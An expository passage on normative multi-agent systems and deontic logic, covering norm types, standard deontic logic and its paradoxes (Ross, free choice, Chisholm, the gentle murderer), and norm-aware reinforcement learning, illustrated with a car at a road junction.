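# Norm-governed multi-agent systems, deontic logic and reputation-based value alignment

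## Norms, agents and learning: the basic ideas

A norm-governed multi-agent system is a group of software agents together with rules about how they ought to behave, which the agents can break. An agent is a program that perceives its environment, reacts to changes in it, pursues goals without step-by-step direction from a person, and interacts with other agents. A goal here is a condition that the program's builder designed it to bring about, and the term implies nothing about an inner life. Examples of agents include trading programs on an electronic marketplace and the controllers of driverless cars that share a road. Research on these systems draws on deontic logic (the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission), law, sociology and, more recently, machine learning.

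The rules matter because nobody controls the whole system. Different companies build the agents, each agent serves its owner, and the designer of the marketplace cannot rewrite the agents' programs but still cares about the overall outcome. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes the problem as making the system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy, and lists some answers from Verhagen's earlier work. A central controller could direct everyone, which would greatly reduce the agents' autonomy. Designers could build "social laws" into the agents. Or the agents could coordinate through the structure around them, which includes learning its norms. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) call the general idea of regulation "control despite autonomy", in which someone issues a rule, agents obey or disobey it, and someone enforces,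 updates and eventually revokes it.

### A car at a junction

A car has to cross a busy junction from west to east, and its goal is to do so quickly. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) simulates this junction to test a learning method that scales an agent's reward by its record of compliance. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the car has to give way to vehicles travelling from north to south. Drivers are also expected to speed up and slow down smoothly, but this expectation is not written as a rule, and a model learns it from simulated human drivers.

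Their junction has no police officer. Adding one is useful because she may wave the car on when the right-of-way rule would require it to wait, and a good account of norms has to explain such cases.

### What separates a norm from other things that shape behaviour

A norm is a rule about what agents ought to do, must not do or may do. Agents can violate norms, unlike physical constraints. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a rule against riding a train without a ticket. If the railway fences off the platform and installs a gate that opens only for a valid ticket, nobody can break the rule any more, and a physical constraint has replaced the norm. A speed limiter in a car's engine would likewise make it impossible to break a 50 km/h limit.

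Duties to act are harder to build into the environment than prohibitions. A gate can keep someone off a platform, but no similar barrier can force an autonomous agent to pay for goods. The seller can attach a consequence to non-payment by withholding the goods, but the buyer may still decide that the consequence is worth accepting.

Boella and colleagues therefore call norms soft constraints. A system with soft constraints has to monitor behaviour and have a response ready for when an agent breaks one. Boella and colleagues also note that permissions are not constraints. An obligation to wait rules out some of the things the car could do, whereas the officer's permission to cross changes the car's normative situation without ruling anything out.

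Goals also differ from norms. The sociologist Therborn, whom Boella and colleagues discuss, distinguishes doing something because it is right from doing it because it leads to some end. Both motives can lead to the same action. A car that stops for the north-south vehicle only to avoid a collision complies with the right-of-way rule, but the rule is not its reason for stopping, and an observer could not tell the difference. This is mostly not a problem for software, since Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system without assuming anything about the agents' inner workings.

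The distinction between norms and preferences is contested. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects to learning methods that treat compliance as one more score to balance against task success, arguing that norms impose obligations and obligations are not negotiable. This seems right for the right-of-way rule but less obviously right for smooth acceleration. Varys and colleagues treat social norms as a society's preferences over the actions that the law allows, and an agent in their method may depart from those preferences but incurs a penalty. Whether a norm differs from a preference therefore probably depends on the norm.

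Finally, norms regulate interactions between individuals, so a regularity in one individual's behaviour is only a habit. For example, if the car always brakes early because its brakes are worn, no norm is involved.

### Kinds of norm

Regulative norms, such as the speed limit, oblige, forbid or permit actions. Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and they create what the philosopher John Searle called institutional facts out of brute facts. In Alcaraz's shop example, taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. At the junction, an arm movement by a person in uniform counts as a signal to proceed. This constitutive norm only establishes the fact that the officer has signalled, and a regulative norm attaches a permission to that fact.

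The logician Georg Henrik von Wright made a similar division. According to Andrighetto and colleagues, his determinative rules correspond to constitutive norms, and his prescriptions make actions obligatory, permitted or prohibited. He also recognised technical rules, about what one must do to achieve a goal ("to stop by the line, brake now"); a driver who ignores this rule only fails to stop by the line. A complete prescription specifies who is subject to it, the action, the circumstances, and whether the action is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. The right-of-way rule, for example, prohibits drivers coming from the west from entering the junction while a north-south vehicle is approaching.

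Norms also differ in where they come from and what backs them. An authority issues legal norms, such as the speed limit, and typically attaches formal penalties. Social norms usually grow out of mutual expectations, and people treat someone who breaks one differently, so the offender may lose standing among friends. The expectation of smooth acceleration is a social norm. Moral norms promote values that the members of a group share, so someone who holds those values and breaks the norm acts against their own standards. An example is the norm against endangering strangers to save a few seconds. These categories overlap a good deal. Cutting in front of the north-south vehicle breaks the law, angers its driver and puts people at risk. Andrighetto and colleagues also allow that moral norms might be a special kind of social norm.

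A social norm can influence an agent only if the agent's decision-making responds to its standing with others. People's decision-making already does, but designers who want social norms to influence programs have to build this response in. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that the common belief-desire-intention design, in which an agent chooses actions from its stored beliefs, desires and intentions, has no built-in social attitudes.

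### Two definitions of a normative system

A normative system is a set of norms that apply together in one domain, such as the traffic rules in force at the junction. That is the everyday definition, and Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin rejected it in their 1971 book *Normative Systems*. In the passage that Boella and colleagues quote, they define a normative system by its consequences instead. Take a set of sentences $\alpha$, and look at the pairs $(p, q)$ where $q$ follows logically from $p$ together with $\alpha$:

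$$\alpha \cup \{p\} \vdash q$$

Suppose $p$ describes a case ("a vehicle is approaching from the north") and $q$ gives a solution, meaning the normative status of some action ("entering the junction is forbidden"). Then the pair is normative, and one such pair is enough to make $\alpha$ a normative system. The advantage is that $\alpha$ may contain sentences that are not norms. For example, a traffic code needs a definition of "vehicle". The definition imposes no obligations itself, but whether a car has to wait for a bicycle may depend on it.

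John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, editors of the 1993 book *Deontic Logic in Computer Science*, define a normative system differently, as one in whose behaviour norms play a role and which cannot be adequately described without normative concepts. Here "system" refers to the thing that behaves, such as a computer system or a group of agents, rather than to a set of sentences.

Deontic logic adds a distinction between actual and ideal behaviour. Meyer and Wieringa complained that most specifications of computer systems excluded illegal behaviour. If the specification of a road junction states that no car ever enters while a north-south vehicle is approaching, it gives no guidance when a car does enter. It doesn't cover whether the car should stop where it is or clear the junction as fast as it can, or who records the violation. To cover these things, the specification has to describe the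 behaviour as both possible and wrong, and Meyer and Wieringa recommended deontic logic because it can do that.

Boella and colleagues build on this to define a normative *multi-agent* system as a multi-agent system combined with one or more normative systems. The agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems determine how far the agents may change those norms. Presumably, a normative system can allow no changes at all, just as the car at the junction cannot change the speed limit.

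### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new state. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R\rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ gives the actions available in each. The function $P(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward function. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

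Training aims at a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A low $\gamma$ makes the agent short-sighted.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. The car loses 1 point for every step it spends waiting and gains 10 when it clears the junction, after which the episode ends. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. If the car waits two steps for the north-south vehicle and then crosses, its return is

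$$-1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$$

If the agent cuts in and clears the junction in the first step, its return is 10. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 lifts the return from waiting to about 7.8, which is still worse. Cutting in earns more because the reward function contains no term for priority. Varys and colleagues gave their simulated car a reward with the same tendency. It increases with speed, and they note that it motivates the agent to break any norm that slows it down.

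The agent does not usually know $P$ or $R$ in advance. A common method, Q-learning, has it keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for "wait" starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Waiting loses the agent 1 point and leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 10. The new estimate for "wait" is $0.5 \times (-1 + 0.9 \times 10) = 4$. Repeating the same experience moves it towards 8. Once the estimates have settled, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

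The right-of-way rule is about approaching vehicles, but a state might be a list of speeds and positions, or the pixels of a camera image. The labelled Markov decision process gives norms facts to refer to by adding a function $L$ that assigns to each state the set of facts true in it. One state at the junction might have the labels *in the junction*, *priority vehicle approaching* and *waved on by officer*. Alcaraz remarks that a program can compute labels as the agent enters a state, which helps when there are too many states to list.

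A label only records a fact. The first two labels together amount to a violation of the right-of-way rule unless the third is also present, and drawing that conclusion requires a norm with an exception. Smooth acceleration is harder to label because detecting a jolt requires comparing successive speeds. A label on a single state can capture a jolt only if the state includes some memory of the preceding ones.

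### From von Wright to norm-aware learning agents

Von Wright's 1951 paper "Deontic Logic" essentially founded the discipline, according to McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*. For decades, mainly philosophers and legal theorists studied the subject. According to the *Review of deontic logic in computer science*, computer scientists held their first workshop on it in Amsterdam in December 1991, and most of the papers in Meyer and Wieringa's book came from that workshop. In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws for societies of artificial agents, in which the designer fixes the norms in advance.

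The two lines of work met in April 2005 at a symposium in Hatfield, England, whose proceedings are AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). A second meeting followed in March 2007 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) report in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* that the participants took four days to agree on a new definition, which emphasised mechanisms for creating, communicating, modifying and enforcing norms, and for detecting violations. They saw this as a shift from a legalistic view, in which norms come from above and are backed by sanctions, towards one in which norms emerge from the agents' interaction. When participants voted on future scenarios, more than half the votes went to social settings such as online virtual worlds, and fewer than a fifth to electronic commerce.

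Further Dagstuhl seminars took place in 2009, 2012 and 2015. Researchers were slow to agree on foundations. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the report on the 2012 seminar, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that many researchers were developing their own ad hoc concepts because there was no unified theory.

Work on learning agents came from a separate field, safe reinforcement learning. A 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding, which keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. Varys and colleagues cite it among the methods that start from written rules, while their own 2025 method combines written rules with norms learned from data. Alcaraz's 2026 thesis returns to the symbolic tradition by using programs that reason about norms by weighing arguments to supervise an agent during reinforcement learning. His supervisor, Leendert van der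 Torre, co-organised the 2005 symposium.

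## Obligation and permission as logical operators

Deontic logicians write "it is obligatory that" as an operator, $O$, placed in front of a sentence. If $e$ stands for "the car enters the junction ahead of the north-south vehicle", then $O\neg e$ means that the car ought not to do this. $O$ and the negation sign are enough to define prohibition and permission. A sentence $p$ describes something forbidden when its negation is obligatory ($O\neg p$), and something permitted when its negation is not obligatory ($\neg O\neg p$, or $Pp$ for short). $P$ no longer stands for transition probabilities here.

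The scheme follows the logic of necessity, in which "possible" means "not necessarily false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the comparison back to at least the tenth century in Islamic thought. The principle that whatever is necessary is true does not carry over to obligation, because drivers sometimes cut in when they ought not to.

### Standard deontic logic

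The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. The sign $\vdash$ marks a theorem.

$$\text{K:}\quad O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (Op \rightarrow Oq)$$

$$\text{D:}\quad Op \rightarrow \neg O\neg p$$

$$\text{Necessitation:}\quad \text{if } \vdash p \text{ then } \vdash Op$$

Suppose it is obligatory that the car gives way, and obligatory that it brakes if it gives way. By axiom K, it ought to brake. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, so the car cannot have both a duty to wait and a duty not to wait. Given the definition of $P$, axiom D also implies that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The necessitation rule makes every theorem obligatory, including trivial ones such as "the car waits or does not wait".

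K and necessitation together produce an inheritance rule, under which every logical consequence of something obligatory is also obligatory. If $p \rightarrow q$ is a theorem, necessitation gives $O(p \rightarrow q)$, and K then gives $Op \rightarrow Oq$. This rule causes most of the problems described below.

Necessitation is hard to defend on its merits. It makes "wait or do not wait" obligatory, but no driver can violate that, so it is hardly a norm. Von Wright rejected the rule in 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* report that Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn later rejected it for "ought" because they thought an "ought" must be possible to violate. The rule also makes "nothing is obligatory" a logical falsehood, though that was presumably true before any agents existed. Logicians mostly keep necessitation because it places the system among the well-studied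 "normal" modal logics. The empty obligations probably do little harm in practice, since no agent can break them.

Von Wright's 1951 system could not express a violation such as $e \wedge O\neg e$, where a car has entered although entering is forbidden. His letters stood for kinds of act, such as "entering", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* explains. He could therefore write that entering is forbidden, but not that a car has entered. Other logicians soon let the letters stand for whole sentences, and von Wright followed them.

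### Ideal worlds

The usual semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, in which everything obligatory at that world holds. $Op$ is true at a world if $p$ is true in all its ideal alternatives, and $Pp$ is true if $p$ is true in at least one. Every world must have at least one ideal alternative, because at a world with none, $Op$ and $O\neg p$ would both be trivially true and axiom D would fail.

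This small model describes the junction as a north-south vehicle approaches. Let $l$ stand for "the car stops right at the line".

| World | Car cuts in ($e$) | Car stops right at the line ($l$) |
|---|---|---|
| $w_0$ (actual) | yes | no |
| $w_1$ | no | yes |
| $w_2$ | no | no, it stops a few metres short |

The ideal alternatives of all three worlds are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Three formulas, evaluated at $w_0$, come out as follows.

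- $O\neg e$ is true, because the car does not cut in at $w_1$ or $w_2$.
- $Pl$ is true, because the car stops right at the line in $w_1$. It stops short in $w_2$, so $P\neg l$ is true as well, and the choice of stopping place is optional.
- $O\neg e \rightarrow \neg e$ is false, because the car has a duty not to cut in and cuts in anyway.

The third result shows that the model covers illegal behaviour, as Meyer and Wieringa wanted. However, the model only separates ideal worlds from the rest, so if we added a world in which the car cuts in at 90 km/h, that world would count as non-ideal in the same way as $w_0$.

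A ranking of worlds from better to worse can capture the difference. In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) proved that standard deontic logic is the logic of such rankings when each world is as good as itself, the ordering is transitive and any two worlds are comparable. His semantics does not require a best world.

### Anderson's reduction

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to define $O$ instead of taking it as basic. Anderson's version starts from the logic of necessity, where $\Box p$ means "necessarily $p$" and $\Diamond p$ means "possibly $p$". It adds one constant, $V$, for "someone has violated a norm". Something is then obligatory if its absence necessarily brings a violation:

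$$Op \;=_{df}\; \Box(\neg p \rightarrow V)$$

The only extra axiom is $\neg\Box V$, which means violation is avoidable. Kanger used the opposite constant, which means "all normative demands are met", and the two versions are practically equivalent.

Axiom D no longer needs to be assumed. If $p$ and $\neg p$ were both obligatory, each would necessarily bring a violation. One of the two always holds, so a violation would be necessary, which contradicts $\neg\Box V$.

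In the junction model, let all three worlds be possible and let $V$ be true only at $w_0$. Cutting in occurs only at $w_0$, where $V$ is true, so $O\neg e$ is true as before. Stopping short occurs at $w_2$, where $V$ is false, so stopping right at the line is not obligatory.

The reduction recovers every theorem of standard deontic logic, so logicians can study obligations using the existing theory of modal logic. It also makes a violation a fact that can hold in a state, much like a label in a labelled Markov decision process. Meyer used this in 1988 in a logic of programs, where $[\alpha]V$ means that performing action $\alpha$ necessarily leads to a violation, so $\alpha$ is forbidden. An action is obligatory if not performing it leads to a violation. The single constant $V$ does not record which norm the agent broke, so a system that has to respond differently to speeding and to cutting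 in would need several constants.

Another consequence of the reduction is that whatever is obligatory is possible ($Op \rightarrow \Diamond p$). This principle is less plausible than it sounds, because someone who owes \$10 and has just gambled away all his money still owes the \$10, yet the reduction makes his debt inconsistent with his inability to pay. With the natural assumption that whatever is necessary is true, the reduction also proves $O(Op \rightarrow p)$, "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", which standard deontic logic does not prove.

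Whether the definition explains what an obligation *is* depends on how one reads the constant $V$. If $V$ means that someone has failed in an obligation, the definition looks circular. Anderson at first read it as something like "there is a liability to sanction", which avoids the circularity unless "liability" means that punishment is permitted. But some duties, such as a general duty to give to charity, arguably give nobody the right to punish people who neglect them. The reduction is formally useful despite these problems.

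### Post the letter or burn it

Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, published the most famous objection to the inheritance rule in 1941. He was criticizing the idea that we can work out what follows from a command, such as "Post the letter!", by working out what follows from the matching description, "the letter is posted". Here $p$ stands for posting the letter and $b$ for burning it.

1. $Op$ (the letter ought to be posted)
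2. $\vdash p \rightarrow (p \vee b)$, by propositional logic
3. $\vdash O(p \rightarrow (p \vee b))$, by necessitation
4. $\vdash Op \rightarrow O(p \vee b)$, by K
5. $O(p \vee b)$, from 1 and 4

So anyone who ought to post the letter also ought to post it or burn it. Burning it violates the first obligation but fulfils the second.

The result is less damaging than it first looks. If nobody can both post and burn the letter, standard deontic logic also yields $O\neg b$, so burning it remains forbidden. The system also does not produce a duty to burn the letter once someone has failed to post it. Persson's *Alf Ross’ paradox* sets out the two principles from which Sven Danielsson's discussion of the paradox started. The first resembles the inheritance rule. The second states that if you ought to do $a$ or $b$, and you do not do $a$, you ought to do $b$. Standard deontic logic does not contain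 the second principle. If the letter gets posted in every ideal world, then $O(p \vee b)$ is true and $Ob$ is false, whatever happens in the actual world. Persson (2009) argues in *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross’ paradox* that deriving a duty to burn requires a special reading of "post or burn", on which neither option ranks above the other and both rank above everything else. That reading does not follow from "post the letter".

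A common reply is therefore that step 5 is true but misleading, because someone who knows that the letter ought to be posted, and says only that it ought to be posted or burned, withholds relevant information. Héctor-Neri Castañeda defended a version of this reply. Danielsson objected with a second example, which Lindström quotes in *Ross’ och Priors paradoxer*. If this reply is right, "post the letter or warn that you won't" is true in the same way as "post the letter or burn it", and equally improper to say if neither warning nor burning is permitted. Danielsson found this implausible in some situations, while Lindström answered that Danielsson had misread him.

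Appeals to conversation also work less well for a related case. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed. If we write this as $O(h \wedge r)$, with $h$ for the help and $r$ for the robbery, the inheritance rule gives $Or$, which means that the robbery ought to have happened. This sounds false, not merely unhelpful. Castañeda and others blamed the translation, because the robbery is a condition for the duty to help and not part of what ought to be.

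Other logicians, among them Frank Jackson, Lou Goble and Sven Ove Hansson, gave up the inheritance rule. A more general semantics makes this possible by listing, for each world, the propositions that are obligatory there, without requiring the list to include their consequences. The cost is considerable. Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen*, remarks that not much of von Wright's 1951 logic survives without the principle. Von Wright's own *Deontic Logics* shows why. If permission and obligation are interdefinable, then Ross's formula $Op \rightarrow O(p \vee q)$ has the same logical structure as

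$$\neg Pp \rightarrow \neg P(p \wedge q)$$

At the junction, this means that if cutting in is forbidden, cutting in with the headlights on is forbidden too. An agent needs that inference constantly. Anyone who rejects Ross's formula has to justify the inference another way, and for most software, keeping the odd disjunction seems the smaller problem.

### Work or relax

Permission raises a puzzle that points the other way, because here the standard logic yields too little. In *Deontic Logics* von Wright observes that if he tells somebody "you may work or relax", he normally means that the person may work and may also relax. That suggests the principle of free-choice permission:

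$$P(p \vee q) \rightarrow (Pp \wedge Pq)$$

Standard deontic logic does not contain this principle. In the junction model, $P(l \vee e)$ is true because the car stops right at the line in one ideal world, but $Pe$ is false. So "the car may stop right at the line or cut in" is true even though cutting in is forbidden.

Adding the principle as an axiom has drastic effects, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* derives:

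1. $\vdash \neg(p \vee q) \rightarrow \neg p$, by propositional logic
2. $\vdash O\neg(p \vee q) \rightarrow O\neg p$, by the inheritance rule
3. $\vdash Pp \rightarrow P(p \vee q)$, by reversing step 2 and using the definition of $P$
4. $\vdash Pp \rightarrow Pq$, by free choice

In the enlarged system, if the car may stop at the line, it may do anything. Something is always permitted in the standard system, so in the enlarged system everything is permitted and nothing is obligatory. But necessitation makes tautologies obligatory, so the enlarged system contradicts itself.

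Schulz (2005), in *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission*, keeps the logic unchanged and attributes the inference to how people interpret each other in conversation. Hearers assume that a speaker is cooperative and knows what is permitted. If only working were allowed, such a speaker would have said "you may work", so hearers conclude that both options are open. This fits the fact that the inference disappears when the speaker adds "but I don't know which". However, the separate permissions no longer follow logically from the rule. A program that reads a traffic code would therefore need either a model of how drafters choose their words or a person to write out each permission.

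Another option is to change what permission means. *Obligation, Free Choice and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* describes an "open" reading, on which an action is permitted if every way of doing it is permitted. Free choice is valid on this reading, because every way of working is also a way of working or relaxing. However, permission for an action then also covers combining it with any other action, which few everyday permissions do. For example, stopping right at the line and playing loud music is one way of stopping right at the line, so permission to stop there would also cover the music.

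Other proposals try to limit the damage:

- Gabbay, Gammaitoni and Sun (2013), in *The paradoxes of permission*, use separate operators for actions and propositions, with the aim of making free choice consistent.
- *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) presents six systems that admit a guarded form of the principle and do not require a weaker logic of obligation.
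- Shubert (2019) argues that in situations of choice "you may work or relax" simply translates as $Pp \wedge Pq$. No special axiom is then necessary, but whoever does the translation has to recognise which situations involve a choice.

### Weak and strong permission

Both puzzles assume that permission is the absence of a prohibition, which logicians call weak permission. A strong permission is explicit and works as an exception to an obligation or prohibition.

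Weak and strong permission differ when an authority has not considered a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a website that stores people's search data before any law covers the practice. The storage is weakly permitted because no law forbids it, but it is not strongly permitted because no law explicitly allows it. A later general prohibition on storing personal data would end the weak permission as soon as it applied, whereas an explicit permission for search data could survive as an exception.

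Standard deontic logic has no room for the unregulated case. It is a theorem that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, where "optional" means that both doing it and not doing it are permitted:

$$Op \vee (Pp \wedge P\neg p) \vee O\neg p$$

One repair keeps the theorem and adds an operator $N$ for "according to this normative system". A legal gap is then a case in which none of $N(Op)$, $N(Pp \wedge P\neg p)$ and $N(O\neg p)$ is true. $N(Op \vee (Pp \wedge P\neg p) \vee O\neg p)$ can still be true, so the law may imply that storage is obligatory, optional or forbidden without implying which.

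The police officer's wave at the junction is a strong permission, which the standard system also cannot represent. If $Pe$ abbreviates $\neg O\neg e$, the permission to enter contradicts the rule against entering. Representing the permission as an exception to the rule requires a way for one norm to override another.

### Can a norm be true?

The operator $N$ is used to describe what a normative system contains, not to issue norms. This distinction bears on Jørgensen's dilemma, an older doubt about whether deontic logic is possible, named after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen. On the usual account of logic, only sentences that are true or false can follow from one another. "Give way!" is neither true nor false, yet "Give way to this van!" seems to follow from "Give way to all vehicles from the north!" and the fact that the van is coming from the north.

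Ross originally used his letter example in this dispute to argue against a logic of norms. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law. Alf Ross's Insights* notes that, if Ross is right, legal norms only appear to behave logically. Ross later moved away from complete rejection, and *Directives and Norms* (Ross, 1968) treats deontic logic as possible, with an "or" that behaves differently in directives than in descriptions.

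The most common answer distinguishes norms from statements about norms. "You may park here for one hour" creates a permission when the competent authority says it, and is then arguably neither true nor false. A passer-by who says the same words to a stranger is reporting a municipal regulation and may be wrong. Logicians can restrict deontic logic to such reports. Some philosophers reply that the two uses overlap, since an authority who grants a permission also makes it true that the person is permitted to park.

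Confining the logic to reports works well for software, because a program can check whether its stored traffic code forbids an action without deciding whether the code is "true". But it leaves open whether a code that requires $p$ and also requires $q$ requires both together. Under the possible-worlds semantics, it does, because both hold in every ideal world, though the semantics does not explain how the individual norms produced the set of ideal worlds. Some logicians therefore drop truth values for norms and treat norms as rules that generate obligations from facts, as in input/output logic.

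### Obligations with conditions

Most norms, like the right-of-way rule, are conditional. Let $a$ mean that a north-south vehicle approaches and $g$ that the car gives way. Both obvious translations of the rule into standard deontic logic fail.

- $a \rightarrow Og$ is automatically true whenever no vehicle is approaching. But so is $a \rightarrow O\neg g$, so on an empty road a rule requiring drivers to cut in would count as true as well.
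- $O(a \rightarrow g)$ follows from $O\neg a$. If a condition is itself forbidden, then *everything* is obligatory on that condition. Von Wright counts this as another variant of Ross's formula.

Logicians therefore introduced a two-place operator, $O(p \mid q)$, which means that $p$ is obligatory when $q$ holds. In 1969 Bengt Hansson gave it a semantics based on ranking possible worlds, in which $O(p \mid q)$ is true if $p$ holds in all the best worlds among those where $q$ holds. The unconditional $Op$ becomes $O(p \mid \top)$, where $\top$ is a tautology, so it is true if $p$ holds in all the best worlds overall.

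Suppose that the worst worlds are those where a vehicle approaches and the car fails to give way, and that all other worlds are equally good. Among the worlds where a vehicle approaches, the best are those where the car gives way, so $O(g \mid a)$ is true. The unconditional $Og$ is false, because the best worlds overall include some where no vehicle approaches and the car does not give way.

An agent at the junction needs to get from the conditional norm to a duty that applies now. Logicians call this step detachment, and it comes in two forms:

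$$\text{Factual detachment:}\quad q,\; O(p \mid q) \;\vdash\; Op$$

$$\text{Deontic detachment:}\quad Oq,\; O(p \mid q) \;\vdash\; Op$$

Factual detachment derives obligations from facts, as when a car ought to give way because a vehicle is approaching. Deontic detachment derives them from other obligations. For example, if the car ought to give way, and ought to stop behind the line if it gives way, then it ought to stop behind the line. Accepting both without restriction produces contradictory duties in Chisholm's puzzle about a man who fails to help his neighbours, so logicians have tended to choose one.

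Hansson's semantics does not support factual detachment. In the example above, $Og$ remains false even if $a$ is true in the actual world and $O(g \mid a)$ is true. This is a serious drawback for agent builders, because a conditional norm is of little use if facts never activate it. Supporters of factual detachment keep a one-place $O$ and combine it with a stronger "if" than that of propositional logic. On their approach, however, a wrongdoer's future choices help determine his present duties, even while he could still choose otherwise.

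Many defenders of the ranking approach accept a compromise. They allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it:

$$\Box q \wedge O(p \mid q) \rightarrow Op$$

The driver at the junction cannot make the approaching van disappear, so worlds with an empty road drop out of the comparison. She gives way in all the best worlds that remain, and therefore now has an unconditional duty to give way.

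## Duties that apply after a violation

The driver in the last example can still give way, but traffic rules also have to cover drivers who are already in breach. Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni, computer scientists at TU Wien, give an example in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). A car must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to make more room ahead.

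The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when another obligation, the primary one, is violated. Slowing down gives the car more room ahead, so it can brake gently later. This makes a rear-end collision less likely, even though slowing down does not reopen the gap behind and may briefly shrink it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists everyday cases, such as paying a fine for overdue library books or apologising to a friend you have hurt. Much of the law on compensation and punishment has this form, so a logic of norms is of little use if it cannot express such obligations.

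### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic has trouble with these obligations. His example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let $h$ stand for "Jones goes to help" and $t$ for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most direct translation leads to a contradiction:

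1. $Oh$
2. $O(h \rightarrow t)$
3. $\neg h \rightarrow O\neg t$
4. $\neg h$
5. $Oh \rightarrow Ot$, from 2 by axiom K
6. $Ot$, from 1 and 5
7. $O\neg t$, from 3 and 4
8. $\neg O\neg t$, from 6 by axiom D, which contradicts line 7

The translation is an obvious possible cause of the problem, because it puts $O$ in front of the whole conditional in sentence 2 but inside the conditional in sentence 3. There are four ways to place the two operators.

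| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $O(h \rightarrow t)$ | $\neg h \rightarrow O\neg t$ | contradiction |
| $O(h \rightarrow t)$ | $O(\neg h \rightarrow \neg t)$ | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| $h \rightarrow Ot$ | $\neg h \rightarrow O\neg t$ | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| $h \rightarrow Ot$ | $O(\neg h \rightarrow \neg t)$ | both of these redundancies |

The redundancies are the same faults found in both translations of the right-of-way rule. Since $h \rightarrow (\neg h \rightarrow \neg t)$ is a theorem, the inheritance rule turns $Oh$ into $O(\neg h \rightarrow \neg t)$, and also into $O(\neg h \rightarrow t)$. So the duty to help implies both that Jones ought to keep quiet if he stays at home and that he ought to ring his neighbours if he stays at home. Similarly, $h \rightarrow Ot$ follows from the fact that Jones does not go, although in the original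 sentences what he should say if he goes does not depend on whether he goes.

Giving up axiom D would remove the contradiction, but $Ot$ and $O\neg t$ would still be derivable. Together they give $O(t \wedge \neg t)$, which by inheritance makes everything obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a further problem, the pragmatic oddity, with a promise. You ought to keep your promise, and if you don't, you ought to apologise. If you break it, the standard logic yields a duty to keep the promise *and* apologise for not keeping it, even on the consistent translation in the third row of the table.

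According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all deontic logicians now accept that a one-place $O$ and the ordinary "if" cannot express sentence 3. They still disagree about what to use instead.

### The gentle murderer

James Forrester published a shorter puzzle in 1984. John Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. With $k$ for the killing and $g$ for killing her gently, the derivation is:

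1. $O\neg k$
2. $k \rightarrow Og$
3. $k$
4. $Og$, from 2 and 3
5. $\vdash g \rightarrow k$, because killing gently is killing
6. $Og \rightarrow Ok$, from 5 by the inheritance rule
7. $Ok$, from 4 and 6

So Doe ought to kill his mother. By axiom D this contradicts line 1, but line 7 would be unacceptable even without the contradiction.

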